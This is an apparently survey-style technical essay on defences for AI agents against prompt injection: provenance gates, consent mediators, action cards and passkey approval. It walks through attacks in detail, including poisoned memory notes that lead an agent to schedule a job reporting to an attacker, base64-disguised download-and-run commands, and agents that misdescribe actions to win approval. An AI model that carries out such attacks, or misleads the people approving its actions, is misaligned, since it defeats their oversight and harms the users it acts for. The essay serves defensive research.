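*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It adds 60 longer tasks that all require this, each with at least one helpful instruction in outside content. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these. PAUTH wasn't tested on them, and its own results are also weak evidence of how it handles changing tasks, because most of its test tasks come from AgentDojo.

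PAUTH would ask about the payment for invoice 4480, or the user could sign a new task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) raises the problem of how to update an agent's permissions safely for a follow-up request when untrusted data is already in its context. Starting a new task avoids this problem because PAUTH's servers derive the new permission only from the signed text, so what the agent has read can't affect the permission directly. If the agent drafts that text, what it has read could still affect the wording, and the user would have to notice.

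Conleash fits changing tasks best, because the user can widen a scope at any point as the agent's needs gradually emerge. But scopes tend to grow, and Wang and colleagues found no production system with a principled way to both widen and narrow them. Conleash's rule language can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", so permission to send Northgate anything in the invoices folder could outlast the job it was for.

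## Tracking where instructions came from and asking the owner: the provenance gate

PAUTH and Conleash both start from a task the user has just set. But some agents run continuously, keep memories between conversations and carry out scheduled jobs, so the text that misleads them may have arrived weeks before the request it affects. By the time of the request, the user may have forgotten where a detail came from.

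In their May 2026 preprint *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot call this pattern a sleeper channel. Untrusted text comes in by one route, such as email, and stays in the agent's memory or files until an ordinary request or a timer causes the agent to use it, often through a different route. Their defence tracks the provenance of everything the agent reads and writes. A gate outside the model lets an action run only if all its sources are trusted or the agent's owner has approved that exact action.

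### A health check from a remembered email

The main example is an attack on OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. An attacker emails a friendly tip about a daily "health check" and includes a web address for the results. The agent summarises the email in a memory note that contains the address. Days later the owner asks it to "set up that daily health-check we got the email about". The agent retrieves the note and schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address.

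OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, but that rule doesn't help because the owner did ask for one. A signed message, as in aiAuthZ, would also pass unless a separate rule excluded the address. OpenClaw also had an approval step for shell commands, but it didn't cover the scheduler, and it checked which command the agent wanted to run but not where the data in the command came from.

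The agent is a confused deputy, and the owner has unknowingly helped the attacker. The request is genuine and the planted address is only data, so a filter for suspicious instructions might find nothing.

### Source tags and inheritance

Each incoming item gets a source tag with three parts:

s = (channel, person, device)

The owner's request might have the tag o = (direct message, owner, laptop), and the email might have the tag e = (email, sender, mail gateway). The owner chooses which combinations of person and device to trust, and this choice applies on every channel. Trusting a whole channel would be too coarse, because it may carry messages from people the owner doesn't trust.

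The program that receives a message tags it according to the sender's authenticated identity. The model can't edit the tag, so an email that claims to be from the owner still has the tag e.

When the agent makes something new out of items b₁ to bₙ, the result inherits the sources of all of them:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

τ(b) is the set of tags that b received on arrival, and Π(b) is the set of all tags that have contributed to b. Tags never disappear. The rule comes from information-flow control, an older method of tracking how data spreads through a program.

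The rule also covers the text the model writes when it calls a tool. Otherwise, the agent could copy the attacker's address from the note into a tool call, where it would appear to have no outside source. Maloyan and Namiot call this paraphrase laundering.

An action's causal record contains the details of the proposed action and everything that has entered the model's context since the session began. The context includes the system prompt, earlier messages, tool results, retrieved notes and any skills (stored instructions for particular jobs) that the agent has loaded. The gate counts all of these items without trying to work out which ones influenced the model.

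### Computing the decision

For an action α, the rule is

Allow(α) ⇔ recognised(α) ∧ traced(α) ∧ (Π_α ⊆ T ∨ granted(α))

where T is the set of trusted tags and Π_α is the union of all the tags in the causal record. An action is recognised if it belongs to a fixed list of consequential actions, such as sending a message, writing a file outside a scratch area, running a shell command or changing the schedule. The gate refuses any other operation that changes something. An action is traced if the host can list the whole causal record and every item in it has at least one source. A grant can't replace either of these conditions.

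Suppose the owner trusts only their own messages from the laptop, so T = {o}. The items behind the health check have these sources:

| Item | Sources |
|---|---|
| System prompt and the owner's request | {o} |
| Memory note about the email | {o, e} |
| Text of the tool call | {o, e} |
| Details of the job, including the address | {o, e} |

The note has both tags because the model wrote it from the email while following the owner's standing instructions. The union is

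Π_α = {o} ∪ {o, e} ∪ {o, e} ∪ {o, e} = {o, e}

Since e is not in T, the first alternative fails. Without a grant, the second fails too, and the gate blocks the job from being created. If the owner had typed the address in a new session and the agent hadn't retrieved the note, the union would have been {o}, and the job would have been created without a question to the owner.

For the owner to grant the action, the gate first needs its action digest:

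δ(α) = SHA-256(kind, causal record, details, target, owner and device)

The host fills in default values and standardises the details beforehand, so the digest covers the job as it will actually run. A grant consists of a digest, a nonce, an expiry time and an issuer. Suppose the digest begins with 7c1e and the owner agrees at 14:00. Using a short nonce for readability, the grant is

g = (7c1e…, 52, 14:15, owner)

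At 14:02 the gate computes the digest again and gets 7c1e…. The grant hasn't expired, the issuer is trusted and nonce 52 is unused, so granted(α) is now true, although Π_α is still {o, e}. The gate marks the nonce as used and the host creates the job. A second attempt at 14:03 fails because the nonce has already been used, and an attempt with a different address fails because the digest no longer matches.

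The digest includes the causal record, so the grant depends on what the agent has read as well as on the job. If the agent opens another email before the host creates the job, the grant no longer matches. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a related design with a one-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, a nonce and the time, but not what the agent has read. That seems more practical, since it is hard to see what the owner gains from being asked again if every detail of the job is the same.

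A one-use grant can also have lasting effects, since this one creates a job that runs every day. Maloyan and Namiot require a new check for each consequential action a skill takes after it is loaded, but they don't say whether each daily report from a scheduled job would pass through the gate again.

### The companion channel

The owner's grants reach the gate through a companion channel that the model cannot write to. Maloyan and Namiot specify that this channel is hardware-attested, meaning a device proves its identity with a key protected by its hardware. They assume such a channel exists and don't build one (a later section covers a working version on a phone). They propose showing the owner the full action on the companion device, though the owner could still miss something in a long description, as the next section discusses.

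In the health-check case, the owner wants the job and is likely to approve it unless the address looks wrong. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that approval prompts should show where data came from. Seeing that the address came from a stranger's email would probably help the owner more than seeing the address alone.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

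The theorem covers every action that the gate lets through. Either all the action's sources are trusted, or a trusted issuer has granted exactly that action over the companion channel and the gate has used up the grant. Maloyan and Namiot give a short proof sketch. The conclusion follows almost directly from the decision rule, so most of the difficulty is in the seven assumptions:

- Every read and write passes through one of ten hooks, which are points where the host calls the gate's code. Five hooks update the source records and five decide whether an action may run. If a program can create a scheduled job by another route, the gate never checks it. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require a sandbox around the agent.
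- The receiving program sets each tag from an authenticated source, and the model can't change it. Without this, the attacker's email could get the tag o, and the job would run without a grant.
- The causal record is complete, or else the gate refuses. If the record could omit the memory note, the union would be {o} and the gate would see only the owner's request.
- Grants arrive only through the companion channel, where the model can't write. Otherwise the agent might be able to approve its own action.
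- The gate verifies who issued each grant, for example with a signature, and doesn't accept a name written in the grant. Without this check, somebody else who could reach the channel could pose as the owner.
- The list of used nonces survives restarts, and the host handles simultaneous requests one at a time. If a restart erased the list, an old grant would work again, and two simultaneous actions might both use one grant. Fresh nonces must also be unique.
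- Nobody can find two actions with the same digest, and the host always encodes the same action in the same way. If two actions shared a digest, approving one would permit the other. Inconsistent encoding would do less harm, because it would mainly cause the gate to reject valid grants.

The last four are requirements for whoever deploys the system, and the researchers did not check them in OpenClaw's code. The first is a form of complete mediation, and probably the hardest to meet when the agent has command-line access.

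Even if all seven hold, the theorem doesn't establish that an action is harmless. Owners can paste a stranger's text into their own messages, and the text then gets the tag o. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memories, makes the wider point that source labels can't give complete protection because they can be assigned without judging whether the text is true. It describes provenance as only correlated with malice. An email from a real health-check company would also be untrusted by default, so the gate would stop that job too until the owner granted it.

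### A warning in the model's context

A simpler defence would show the source tags to the model and ask it to refuse actions with untrusted sources. OpenClaw already did something similar by putting markers around outside content and adding a security warning, but no program enforced either.

Maloyan and Namiot tested whether this warning would stop the health-check attack. They gave a model the exact warning, the memory note inside its markers and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid call that would have scheduled the job with the attacker's address, and in the other it returned an empty object. A two-stage version of the test still produced the attacker's outcome in 7 of 10 trials.

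These samples are small, and the researchers tested one model, which they describe only as "frontier-class". The 95% Wilson intervals run from about 76% to 99% for the first result and from 40% to 89% for the second, and they do not account for differences between models or prompts. The researchers report no matching trials without the warning, so the test shows that the warning was not enough in this case, but it cannot show whether the warning had any effect.

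A larger study by other researchers points the same way. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, used 101 attack tasks to test agents with memories and scheduled jobs. For 66 of the tasks, the attack had to get an instruction into the agent's stored files and then have the agent carry it out in a later session. The researchers tried marking these files as untrusted with three models:

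| Model | Instruction stored, without and with markers | Stored scheduled instruction later carried out, without and with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7%, 3.0% | 100%, 100% |
| GLM-5 | 31.8%, 21.2% | 100%, 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.8%, 56.1% | 89.3%, 90.0% |

The markers made the models less likely to store the instruction, but made little difference once it was stored. GLM-5 seems to be an exception, but a repeat run without the markers varied by about as much. Claude's 3.0% is only two cases out of 66, so its 100% with markers is very weak evidence. In another condition, the researchers told the agents they could inspect and edit their stored files, but no agent removed or corrected an entry unprompted in the later sessions.

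There is a more general reason to keep tags outside the text. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit for any checker that works from text alone. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how easily the two kinds of text can be told apart. It is 0 when they look alike and 1 when they are always distinguishable. If the attacker's email perfectly imitates a real company's, the checker will accept both equally often, however good the model is.

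A source tag adds information that isn't in the text. When the user has left a value to be filled in from a document, though, the tag distinguishes the real email from an imitation only if the system can authenticate the real sender and the owner trusts that sender.

### What the software tests cover

Maloyan and Namiot published a working version of the decision rule with 42 automated tests. Of these, 23 test the rule itself, including attempts to replay a grant. Another 13 check that the OpenClaw code the paper relies on is still where the paper says it is. Three replay the probe's typical output in a simulated host, where the gate refuses the job and the two weaker set-ups allow it. The last three connect the gate to stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduling code.

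The connected version covers five of the ten hooks: receiving messages, writing to memory, retrieving from memory, preparing tool calls and changing the schedule. It doesn't cover creating or loading skills, running shell commands, writing files or sending data out. It could stop the health-check job, but the supplier's planted instruction to forward the contract files ends in an outgoing email, which is an untested route.

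The researchers deferred the field evaluation but have registered a plan for it, with at least 200 runs per condition, attackers who adapt to the defence, and 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much the gate interferes with normal use. Later in 2026, Xu and colleagues described this evaluation as still only preregistered, and their own study doesn't test the gate.

OpenClaw's maintainers had declined an earlier proposal for provenance tags, but its documentation now describes origin labels stored outside the text of each memory. When the system consolidates its memories, it discards untrusted candidates before the model reads them. This filtering might have kept the attacker's address out of long-term memory, though according to the documentation, tools with the right access can still write to the files directly. Unlike Maloyan and Namiot's gate, which restricts what actions may run, this one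 restricts what enters consolidated memory.

### One email and every later action

The causal record includes everything in the session, which makes the gate hard to bypass but means the owner has to grant more actions. Suppose the owner grants the health check and then asks for a dentist reminder at nine. The reminder has nothing to do with the email, but the memory note is still in the session, so the reminder's sources are also {o, e} and the owner has to grant it separately.

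If a session contains n consequential actions and untrusted text enters just before action number j, the owner has to grant

n − j + 1

of them. An agent that reads a web page before the third of ten actions needs eight grants. The grants don't clean the record either. They permit individual actions, and anything the agent then saves to memory inherits both tags.

Researchers who work on information-flow control call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents that pass work to one another, without running any language models. Their labels marked sensitive data rather than untrusted text, but spread by the same kind of rule. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. However, dividing the work can mean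 many more connections to monitor, and no arrangement reliably prevented label creep.

Kolluri and colleagues ran o3-mini on the AgentDojo tasks and counted approvals. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. One that asked only when untrusted content had entered its context, which is close to Maloyan and Namiot's rule, needed 32.4. Even a strict inheritance rule can therefore cut the user's approval prompts by about a third. The reduction would probably be smaller for an agent that runs for weeks, because AgentDojo tasks are short and start with a clean context.

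Frequent approval requests also risk approval fatigue. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions at first and fewer as requests mount up. A fully compromised agent that could keep asking, with no other restrictions on its actions, got a severe action approved in every run. It still succeeded in 92.6% of runs when the reviewer never tired, because every request carried a small chance of a mistake.

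All these figures depend on the assumed reviewer, but the argument applies to the provenance gate. Once a session contains untrusted text, only the owner's judgement can stop a recognised and traced action. Aljumaily and colleagues found that applying fixed rules before requests reached the reviewer helped greatly, and that limiting the number of requests per task made the harm bounded again. Maloyan and Namiot describe no such limit on approval requests, but the strongest version of their defence adds a signed list of the actions each skill may attempt, which would reject some requests before they reach the owner.

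### Removing content from the causal record

The owner can start a new session, which begins with a new causal record. This works for the dentist reminder as long as the agent doesn't retrieve anything tainted from memory. It doesn't work for the health check, because the agent needs the note.

Long sessions also go through compaction, in which a model replaces earlier messages with a summary to save space. In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the summary inherits the source tags of everything it summarises. To produce a summary without the email's tag, the host would have to leave the email and everything the agent derived from it out of the summariser's input, and the agent would lose that information.

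Dropping the tags would be much worse. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and each time the summary entered the conversation as a user message. A permission system that derives its rules from the user's latest message would treat that summary as the user's own words. In one test, the user had already stated whom to pay, but an attacker's notice gave another account. Rules derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules derived from the user's actual words never allowed it.

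The proposed remedy is to authenticate each user message when it arrives and preserve it word for word through compaction. The permission system receives either the complete list of messages in its original order or nothing, while the agent works from the summary. Order and completeness matter because an attacker could otherwise benefit from an old instruction whose later cancellation is missing. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, no attacker's action succeeded.

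A host can also keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. FIDES, a design in the same family as CaMeL, stores the text in a variable that the main model can pass to tools without reading. In Kolluri and colleagues' test, this cut the approvals from 32.4 to 18.8. If the model needs to read the text to decide what to do next, the context becomes tainted as before.

At that point, the user could endorse the text, which relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs, each of which would need its own approval. Endorsing the email reduces ten prompts to one, but if the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent can carry it out without asking. Maloyan and Namiot allow only grants for single actions, which is safer in this respect but much more tedious.

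Other designs narrow the inheritance rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, says that giving each response the labels of everything in the context is sound but may be too conservative. It cites work that identifies which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The dentist reminder could then avoid inheriting the email's tag, since the model doesn't need the email to write it.

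*PerMIT* (2026), a defence for agent memory, checks the values in a sensitive call. Each call needs a value the owner typed, one the owner has already confirmed for that purpose, or a fresh confirmation. The attacker's address would therefore need the owner's confirmation, while a dentist reminder made up of the owner's own words would not. But an email can also influence which action the agent chooses, or when, without supplying any of its values. The supplier's email could prompt the agent to send a genuine contract to an address the owner had confirmed for something else. Counting everything in the session as a possible influence catches this, but also means the dentist reminder needs a grant.

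## Showing the user the real action: the Consent-Integrity Mediator and the Verifiable Action Card

The provenance gate takes the owner's answer from a channel the agent can't write to, so the agent can't forge a "yes". But in many current products, the agent writes the question. Suppose the supplier's email has steered an agent into trying to forward the contract files, and the agent asks the user to approve "a short reply to the supplier about the late delivery". The user taps "approve" on a phone, which signs the correct action digest with a fresh nonce. The approval passes the gateway's checks, and the gateway sends the files. People can't read a digest, so the user relied on the agent's description, which was false.

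Researchers at the security company Checkmarx named this kind of attack Lies-in-the-Loop. Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a compromised agent can summarise a harmful command misleadingly, encode it so nobody can read it, or bury it in harmless text. Checkmarx reported the attack to vendors, who considered it outside their threat models and not a vulnerability to fix.

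### A genuine approval of the wrong transaction

The same thing happened without an AI agent in February 2025, when thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit required several people to approve a transfer from its main store of funds, and they signed with hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* gives an account from Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that helped investigate. The attackers had compromised a developer's computer at Safe{Wallet}, the service Bybit used to collect approvals, and altered its web page. The page showed a routine transfer while the hardware wallets received a different transaction. The signers approved it without checking the full details on their devices.

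Checking might not have helped much. Trezor (2026), a hardware wallet maker, says that for a complex transaction, the computer typically displayed a readable summary while the wallet displayed only a hash or raw data. People in the industry call approving such a request blind signing.

### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures have a principle for this, "what you see is what you sign": the signer should see exactly what the signature covers. It is harder to meet than it sounds. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the slogan is wrong if taken literally, because a signature covers the bits of a document and nobody ever sees those. The signer sees whatever some software makes of them. They propose a more modest requirement,

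F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where F_S is the processing that puts the document on the signer's screen, F_V is the processing on the screen of anyone who later verifies it, and ≡ means that the two results have the same meaning. The results needn't look identical, just as a blurry fax can still be a valid order.

The software that displays the document must also show it accurately. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely hard to confirm that nobody has tampered with the machine. Their method works directly only for plain text.

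Hardware wallets show transactions on their own screen instead of relying on a general-purpose computer, but they still have to translate the transaction into readable terms. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes a shared format for this, which a group of Ethereum developers launched in May 2026. A descriptor for a smart contract (a program on the blockchain that a transaction can call) specifies how to turn the raw data into readable actions, amounts and addresses. Anyone can contribute a descriptor, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet maker decides which sources to trust. If a contract has no descriptor, Trezor's wallets show a blind-signing warning.

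Trezor tells customers that they now know "with certainty" what they are signing. This seems too strong, since a wrong descriptor would make even a secure screen show a wrong description.

### Two differences for agents

Weng applies the principle to coding agents and identifies two differences from wallets. First, the component that describes the action may itself be compromised. A wallet's owner can rely on the device without trusting the computer, but an agent has no comparable part that the user can trust, so a mediator outside the agent has to observe and describe the action. Second, the real action is a low-level event, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. The user needs this event interpreted, and the agent may have disguised it.

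Both look to me like differences of degree, and the earlier cases support that reading.

At Bybit, the compromised web page supplied both the description of the transaction and the transaction that people signed. As Lioy and colleagues note, even an ordinary signed document needs interpreting, and smart-contract data is unreadable without a descriptor. The problem is much harder with agents because of the range of actions they can take. Somebody can describe a contract's functions in advance, but a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can amount to a new program, and an attacker may have written it to be hard to understand.

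### Four conditions and a weaker form

Weng calls the goal consent integrity. Let A be a consequential action and R(A) the description that the user sees. A system has consent integrity if four conditions hold for every such action:

1. Trusted code computes R(A) from A itself and not from anything the agent wrote.
2. R(A) includes every fact about A that matters for security, even if the agent has disguised it. Weng lists network connections, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining higher privileges and writing outside the project's folder.
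3. The request and the answer travel over a trusted path, so the agent can't draw on the request, cover it with an overlay or answer it.
4. An approval given for R(A) never permits a different action A′.

The second condition can't be met in general, because no program can work out what every other program will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker, analyser-relative form. The system must display every security-relevant fact that a given analyser D can reliably extract. If D can't classify something, the system must label it uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same.

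The mediator is meant to eliminate silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs although the user was shown neither the relevant fact nor a warning. It may report that it can't interpret a command, but it must not present a dangerous one as safe.

### One shell command, step by step

Weng's design is called the Consent-Integrity Mediator. In one of the paper's examples, an agent about to run a disguised command describes it as "Apply the recommended editor settings".

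1. The host intercepts the command and passes it to the mediator before anything runs.
2. The mediator decodes it. Part of the command is in base64, an encoding that people can't read but any computer can reverse. The mediator reverses it and finds a second command, which downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately.
3. Running downloaded code is on the list of dangers, so the mediator has to ask the user. It lets commands through without asking if it can establish that they are harmless.
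4. The display opens with a warning that the command executes code fetched from the network, and names the server. Below this are the original command and the decoded one. The agent's sentence about editor settings may also appear, but only with a label marking it as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, the mediator stores the action digest h = H(A).
6. Just before execution, the mediator computes the digest of the command it is about to run. If H(A′) ≠ h, it refuses.

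The digest covers the command but presumably not the script on the server. Whoever controls the server could change the script after the user approves the command, and the command would still match the digest. The user therefore has to decide whether to trust the server.

Even an undisguised command such as "Run deploy.py" could do almost anything, so the mediator analyses the file's contents. It also records where files came from. If the agent wrote a script under the mediator's supervision, the mediator reuses its earlier verdict, and if the script came from the internet, the mediator treats running it as running downloaded code. It treats programs built on the machine as inspectable, although the build may have included third-party code that it never examined.

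The prototype is about 500 lines of Python and implements the decoding, the display text and the digest check. Weng assumes complete mediation and the trusted path rather than implementing them, so steps 1 and 5 are designed but not built. Instead of a commercial agent, the tests used a small program that simulated one by describing a harmless action while attempting a different one.

### Two independent tests

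Weng ran the analyser on two public collections that other people had compiled. GTFOBins catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or send data elsewhere. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 concrete commands. tldr-pages gives 28,798 examples of normal use for 6,503 tools.

| Result | 1,330 abuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |
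| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | about 8.9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |

(The 8.9% comes from subtracting the uninspectable commands from the 95.9% that caused a prompt.)

The analyser prompted for 90.0% of the abuses, but for an even higher share of the ordinary commands. Most of its prompts about abuses only labelled the command's effect as unknown. This label was more common on ordinary commands, so it gives the user no particular reason to be suspicious. A prompt about a specific danger is more informative, because such prompts were over three times as common among the abuses as among the ordinary commands.

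Neither percentage is a rate for daily work. The tldr collection counts each command once, however often people use it, and a developer who mostly uses a few familiar tools might see far fewer prompts. Many of the 133 silent passes also look minor. Of these, 85 wrote to a temporary folder, 19 wrote a file inside the project that would matter only if something used it later, and eight did harmless things such as creating a folder. Weng regards the remaining 21 as real misses, including commands that break out of an otherwise harmless program such as a text editor.

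### The list of trusted tools

The analyser has a list of trusted tools and lets some uses of them through without a prompt. Every silent pass in the abuse test involved a tool on this list. The list also explains most of the prompts in the other test, where 83.4% of the ordinary commands were uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on it.

Shortening the list would reduce the silent passes but push the share of uninspectable commands towards 100%, and users would soon stop reading the prompts. Adding tools would spare users many prompts, but each added tool could be abused in its own way. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands as they arrive can be set between these extremes but can't avoid the trade-off. Analysing programs' behaviour as they run might help, but the prototype doesn't attempt it.

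Hardware wallets have an easier version of this problem. A new descriptor makes a transaction readable, but the owner must still sign it, so adding descriptors doesn't let transactions through without the owner's approval. Owners can tolerate approving every transaction because they sign fairly rarely. A coding agent may run dozens of commands in an hour, so a mediator has to let some through without showing them to the user.

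Weng also reports results on a small set of cases written for the project. The prototype explained 17 of 22 malicious commands and flagged the other five. It let all ten ordinary workflows through without a prompt and refused all three attempts to swap a command after approval. These results are much weaker evidence, because the same person wrote the analyser and the cases, and would naturally include tricks the analyser could handle. An earlier version also had zero silent passes on its own cases, yet it missed common abuses of trusted tools.

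The prototype at one point passed 15.0% of the GTFOBins commands silently, and this fell to 10.0% after Weng added missing checks. If the GTFOBins results prompted those additions, the catalogue is no longer a completely fresh test, and the 10.0% figure may be slightly too low.

### The Verifiable Action Card

A mediator can inspect more in a web page than in a shell command. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built an approval system for agents that operate a browser. In their main example, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields in the form order a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger. A confirmation based on the button's label would ask the user to approve saving a draft.

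Before the agent clicks, trusted code reads the form that the button will submit. It finds the destination site, looks for fields that hold a recipient, an amount or a file, and builds a card like this:

```
Action:     transfer
Site:       northbank.example
Recipient:  mule@evil.com
Amount:     5000
Button:     "Save draft"
Origin:     page
Risk:       elevated
```

The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't restyle it or add text, and "Deny" is the default.

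The system fills in the card's origin and risk lines by comparing the form with what the user typed. If the form contains an outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned, the system attributes it to the page and marks the risk as elevated. It does the same if the agent tries an action that commits the user, such as sending, paying or deleting, when the user only asked to read something. For example, if a user asks for a summary of reviews and a planted instruction leads the agent to submit an email address, the card flags the submission regardless of how the page labels the button.

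A page can also change a form after the user approves it. The system records the approved recipient and amount, checks them against the request about to leave the browser, and stops if they differ. This check is narrower than Weng's digest, which covers the whole command. Its description suggests that it might miss a change to the text of a message.

### What the browser trials measured

The trials used 24 test pages, of which 13 contained attacks and 11 were legitimate. Irshad and colleagues ran five models under four conditions, for 293 trials in total:

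| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Confirmation based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, without marking page text for the model | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The card stopped every attack, while an ordinary confirmation hardly helped. The last row suggests that warning the model about text from the page contributed little, which is consistent with the weak results of such warnings elsewhere.

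However, the user in this test was a short program, not a person. When shown only the page's label, it approved unless the label contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was missing from the task. When shown the card, it denied everything marked as elevated risk. The 0% therefore means that the software flagged every attack that reached a card, and it assumes a user who always obeys the flag. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the two confirmations to the card's truthfulness, but the card also gave the simulated user a risk rating to follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate truthfulness. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) finds a similarly large benefit from trusted rendering, also with simulated approvers.

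The system blocked no legitimate tasks, but the researchers had designed the legitimate pages so that any outside recipient or amount also appeared in the user's instruction. If the user had written "pay Northgate's invoice", the amount would have come from the page, the card would have marked the payment as elevated risk, and the simulated user would have refused to pay a genuine bill. "Email Sarah" would cause the same problem if Sarah's address were external and the user hadn't typed it. The rule is deliberately strict because one of the attacks uses an address that begins with "sarah" but belongs to somebody else.

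Another concern is that the card asked the user for confirmation 0.94 times per legitimate task, almost as often as the ordinary confirmation did. Requests that match the user's instruction need only one tap, which is quick but may teach people to tap without reading.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Three of the five models ran only part of the suite, with between 7 and 20 trials each. The paper refers to 24 scenarios in most places and ten in another, gives the lowest rate of attack success without the card as both 68% and 80%, and calls all five models open-weight although one is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These errors don't affect the main finding that reading the real form exposed attacks the button's label concealed.

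### Forms and shell commands

The large difference between the two sets of results is probably due more to the setting than to the quality of the software. A program can read a web form's named fields and destination without predicting what any other program will do. A shell command, however, may start programs that start others, and its effect can depend on files not named in it.

| | Browser form | Shell command |
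|---|---|---|
| What the mediator can read | Destination, field names and values | The command, and any script it can find |
| What it has to infer | Which field is the recipient or the amount | What the programs will do |
| What it can't observe | What the website does with the data | Much of what happens inside the programs |
| What can change after approval | The form, through the page's own code | Files and downloads that the command uses |

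The browser's advantage has limits. The card identifies a recipient partly by field names, which the page's author chooses. It recognises a commitment by signs such as a submitted form or a send shortcut, but many web applications send data through scripts without using a form. The published rules might miss such an action, which would then go ahead without a card, the browser's version of a silent pass. The 24 pages give little idea of how common this would be, because the researchers built them with forms the system could read. Weng's prototype might also have looked much better without the two outside collections.

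Irshad and colleagues suggest extending their card to file operations and to calls that agents make to other services. This seems most promising for tools with fixed, named fields. If a mail tool has one field for the file and another for the address, the card can easily display "Send this file to this address" accurately. With command-line access, the same agent could send the file in many other ways, and the mediator would again have to decode commands.

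### When each action looks acceptable

Even a truthful card describes only one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Because of a planted instruction, the agent fills a file called report.csv with complete rows from the invoices, and then requests approval to send the auditor that file. The file name, tool and recipient are all accurate and permitted, but the user has forbidden sending the file's contents.

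The researchers built an interface for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It records which files the agent used to make other files, without relying on the agent's account. Its approval request quotes the user's original restriction and states the combined effect in a sentence, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, but leaves the judgement to the user.

They tested it with 80 volunteers, who each decided on six harmless and six harmful requests. Each person used one of four interfaces, so the harmful requests add up to 120 decisions per interface:

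| What the request displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

This study is better evidence about people than the browser trials. Volunteers who saw the exact details still approved more than two fifths of the harmful requests, whereas the simulated user with the Verifiable Action Card approved none. Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of harm, since two thirds of the harmful requests were wrong only because of something earlier in the task. The study was exploratory, with 20 people per interface, and the difference between the log and the ledger could be due to chance.

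The ledger did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. The study also gave them correct statements about the combined effect, which a real system has to compute. In a separate test without people, the software behind the ledger detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a user would have received no warning about the rest.

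## Approval by passkey on a phone: Agent Step-Up and the audit of ten agent runtimes

A truthful description of an action protects the user only if the agent can't answer the approval request itself. Weng's mediator and the provenance gate both assume a protected route for the user's answer, but neither includes one. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published Agent Step-Up (ASU), which uses a passkey on the user's phone to protect the answer. The user signs the action in ASU, whereas in *aiAuthZ*, an earlier paper by the same first author, the user signs a message before the agent has chosen any action.

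### When an approval counts as a second factor

Companies often describe approval prompts as the agent's version of multi-factor authentication, in which a person logs in with, say, a password and a code from their phone. The code helps because a thief who has the password still doesn't have the code. But if the user types both into the same fraudulent web page, the thief gets both and the second factor has added nothing. Kodathala and colleagues turn this into a two-part test for agents:

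- Someone who has compromised the agent still can't produce the approval.
- The approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

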